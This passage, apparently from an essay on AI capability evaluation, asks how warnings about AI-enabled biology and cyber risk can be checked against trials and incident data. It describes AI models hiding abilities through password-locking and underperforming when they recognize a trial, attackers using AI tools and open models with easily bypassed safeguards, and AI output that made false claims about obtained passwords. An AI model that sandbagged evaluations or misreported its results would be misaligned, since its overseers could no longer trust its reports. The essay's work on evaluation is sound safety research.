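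Known reactions may also be easier to find than new ones, since doctors are already looking for them. Niklas Norén and colleagues argued in 2014 that researchers should test methods on reactions that were still emerging when the data were collected. Marie Lindquist and colleagues had done something similar in 2000, when they applied a WHO method to reports from 1993 and checked the results against reference books from 2000. The books listed 44 percent of the drug-reaction pairs that the method flagged and 15 percent of those it didn't. Some of the other flagged pairs may also have been real, since the books listed only confirmed reactions.

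### How Google Flu Trends drifted

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from Google searches. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with past figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects clinics' counts of patients with flu-like illness. They kept the 45 searches that matched best. The estimates were available a week or two before the CDC's.

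Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in the spring of 2009, and Google revised it. It later overestimated flu, and its peak estimate in the winter of 2012–13 was about twice the CDC's. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimate was higher than the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's two-week-old figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google. Combining the projection with Google's estimate reduced the error to 0.23.

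Lazer and colleagues suggest two main causes of the errors. Google chose from 50 million search terms, so some had matched past flu seasons by coincidence, perhaps because people search for them in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which changed what people typed even when the amount of flu stayed the same. The errors were persistent, so Google could have corrected many of them by regularly comparing its estimates with CDC data. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

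This drift could be measured only because health officials kept collecting clinic reports even though search data was faster. AI benchmarks can also drift, for instance when their questions leak into training data. A developer that relies on a quick test has to keep comparing it with a slower, more direct measure of the danger.

### A trial with 153 novices

For misuse, the closest equivalent to a seismogram is a controlled trial of whether an AI model helps people with a risky task. By early 2025 there was a clear need for one in biology, because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do the laboratory work.

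Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, without protocols or a teacher. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, three steps that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

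Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the group without AI (6.6 percent) completed all three steps. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

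This trial is also a partial check on a real warning, the precautionary one Anthropic had issued about Claude Opus 4 a month earlier. Participants could use that model, among others, with its safety filters off. The result suggests that such models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because Anthropic's own trial had measured planning rather than laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates working alone, who didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

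The trial was also too small, because the task turned out to be harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

Different kinds of trial also produce different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computers, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. So a warning that a model can help someone plan an attack could be right even if a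 trial of laboratory skills found no effect.

A trial also goes out of date, unlike a seismogram. By the time Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 did better. So part of the barrier was the models' mistakes rather than the novices' lack of manual skill, and that part is shrinking. The reanalysis can't show whether novices would now finish the work, because nobody repeated the experiment with the corrected advice.

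Repeating such a trial often would be difficult. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, calls these trials expensive, slow and ethically constrained. The versions developers can run before a launch tend to be much weaker. In November 2026, the developer Reflection reported one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It compared novices' plans written using Beam to those written using a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial had few participants and no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant.

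### What users did with the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can compare the model's test results with what users later did. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude's output also sometimes included claims of obtaining passwords that did not work.

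Testing a model on a practice network can't show what attackers want from it or where it fails to help them. If users manage something that the tests suggested was beyond the model, the developer knows that its tests missed an ability. If the tests suggested that the model could do something but no user is seen doing it, the developer learns much less, because users may not have tried or the safeguards may have stopped them. As with spontaneous reports of drug reactions, developers learn from usage logs only about the cases that somebody noticed.

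Nobody has such logs for models that attackers run on their own computers. Security firms sometimes recover part of the record by investigating attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a health care organization in Argentina that CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker gave the AI little more than the target's name and a request for a way in, and after 90 minutes it had found and exploited a common kind of database flaw. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui said attackers often use older open models, whose safeguards are easy to get around.

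### The cyberattacks of fall 2026

Researchers could in principle use incident data to check warnings about a whole field at once, although Abraham and colleagues found that media-based counts hardly tracked official ones even for self-driving cars. The best example of such a check so far is the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made predictions specific enough to check. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, uses fixed terms for probabilities. "Highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent. On November 3, 2026, NCSC chief Richard Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Officials had seen a surge in discoveries of flaws, but not yet a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented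 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its judgment that the attackers used no new weaknesses. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. On December 5 the FBI issued *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the title uses "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order requires it. The FBI described "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement.

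| Earlier warning | What the attacks show so far |
|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: AI highly likely to increase attacks by improving existing methods | Supported, but without a published count |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | Not contradicted, since people still choose targets and supervise |
| Horne, November 2026: possible unprecedented rise in the coming months | Too early to judge, and a rise had already begun |
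| OpenAI, August and September 2026: Astra reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity | Not tested, because the attackers used known weaknesses |

The last row matters most for capability monitoring. A wave of attacks on neglected systems, using cheap open models or illegally resold access, is not evidence that a frontier model can break into well-protected systems on its own. It also doesn't suggest that a frontier model can't, because few attackers could have had access to such a model.

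We also can't tell from the record how much of the rise comes from better models. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers began misusing Artex, a free tool for automated security testing, within weeks of its release in July. If a better tool made old models dangerous, the original tests were too weak to elicit what those models could do. Evaluators could check this by running the old models with Artex on the practice networks they used when the models were new, and seeing whether the scores are much higher.

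Outsiders can't calculate the size of the rise either. The FBI gives no incident count, and the US cybersecurity agency says only that it has responded to "numerous" attacks, according to Skinner. After months of publicity, victims may also be more likely to look for signs of AI and report them. Artex sometimes leaves its name in the traffic it sends, which makes its attacks easy to recognize. A tool that is harder to recognize could do more damage even if fewer of its attacks were counted.

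### When a warning works too well

A warning that leads to good safeguards prevents the harm that would have shown it was right. Drug-safety researchers can still check such a warning when they have figures from before it was issued. In 1980, US health officials began cautioning parents against giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox because of Reye's syndrome, which damages the brain and liver. Ermias Belay and colleagues reported in 1999 that US cases had peaked at 555 in 1980 and had not exceeded 36 in any year since 1987. Such a large fall after the warning is good evidence that it was right.

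A developer that adds safeguards before release has no such earlier period to compare. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and that a dangerous one without safeguards has a 20 percent chance of leading to an attack in a given year. If safeguards stop nine in ten attacks, that chance falls to 2 percent. After a year without an attack, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. Such a year therefore gives almost no support to critics who call the warning a false alarm, or to the company's defenders.

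Leaving the safeguards off wouldn't help much, even if it were acceptable. Severe harm is rare even when the danger is real, so a year without severe harm would then lower the probability of real danger only to 44 percent.

Open models offer a rough comparison group. If an open model matches an earlier hosted one on the same tests, attackers can use it without the hosted model's safeguards, and what they do with it suggests what those safeguards prevented. The comparison is imperfect because defenders have had extra months to prepare, and attackers may prefer one model for its price.

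### A line that no instrument records

Seismologists also chose the level of shaking that counts as damaging, but they could then use an instrument to measure whether the ground passed it. AI developers have no such instrument for capability thresholds. OpenAI confirmed its warning about Astra with further evaluations of its own, which may share the weaknesses of the first ones.

Some assessments of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold don't give a yes or no, so nobody can later score them as correct or false. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists the status of successive models and says that for one of them, ruling out a higher biological threshold had become "less clear." The paper also notes that a model may recognize a trial of its usefulness and underperform, so the trial can have the same fault as the test it is supposed to check.

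A developer can reduce the problem by tying each threshold to something observable. For example, a model could count as having crossed the threshold if novices who use it complete a specified laboratory workflow three times as often as novices who don't. A model could still be dangerous in a way that the workflow doesn't capture. The developer could also give two groups of experts the same evidence and have them decide separately whether the model has crossed the threshold. Frequent disagreement would show that the decision depends heavily on who makes it, though agreement wouldn't prove the experts right.

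### Drills, near misses and published predictions

Evaluators can test their methods on models with an ability that was hidden on purpose, much as drug-safety researchers test theirs on known drug reactions. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. Researchers could regularly mix such models in with ordinary ones and record how many the evaluators caught. The resulting detection rate might be too optimistic, because an ability that researchers lock on purpose may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for other reasons.

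When safeguards prevent harm, near misses can still provide some evidence of whether a warning was right. If a filter blocks a dangerous request, a secure team could run it on an unguarded copy of the model and have experts judge whether the answer would have worked. If most blocked answers would have been useless, the warning was probably exaggerated. In cybersecurity, defenders can detect and count failed attacks. If attempts double while break-ins stay level, the threat has probably grown and the defenses have held. Defenders who counted only break-ins would miss that growth.

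Predictions are more informative when people make them before the result and give numbers. Before anyone knew the outcome of the novice trial, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core steps. Both estimates were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI didn't appear. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's answers. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They may well be wrong, but they stated a link between a trial result and actual harm that most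 capability thresholds leave unstated.

The NCSC issued another warning on December 1 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The centre could make this warning checkable by adding a prediction, such as an 80 percent chance that by June 2027 investigators will have traced at least five break-ins to previously unknown flaws that an AI model found. If they traced none, the next step would be to find out whether the test was easier than a real network or defenders fixed the flaws in time.
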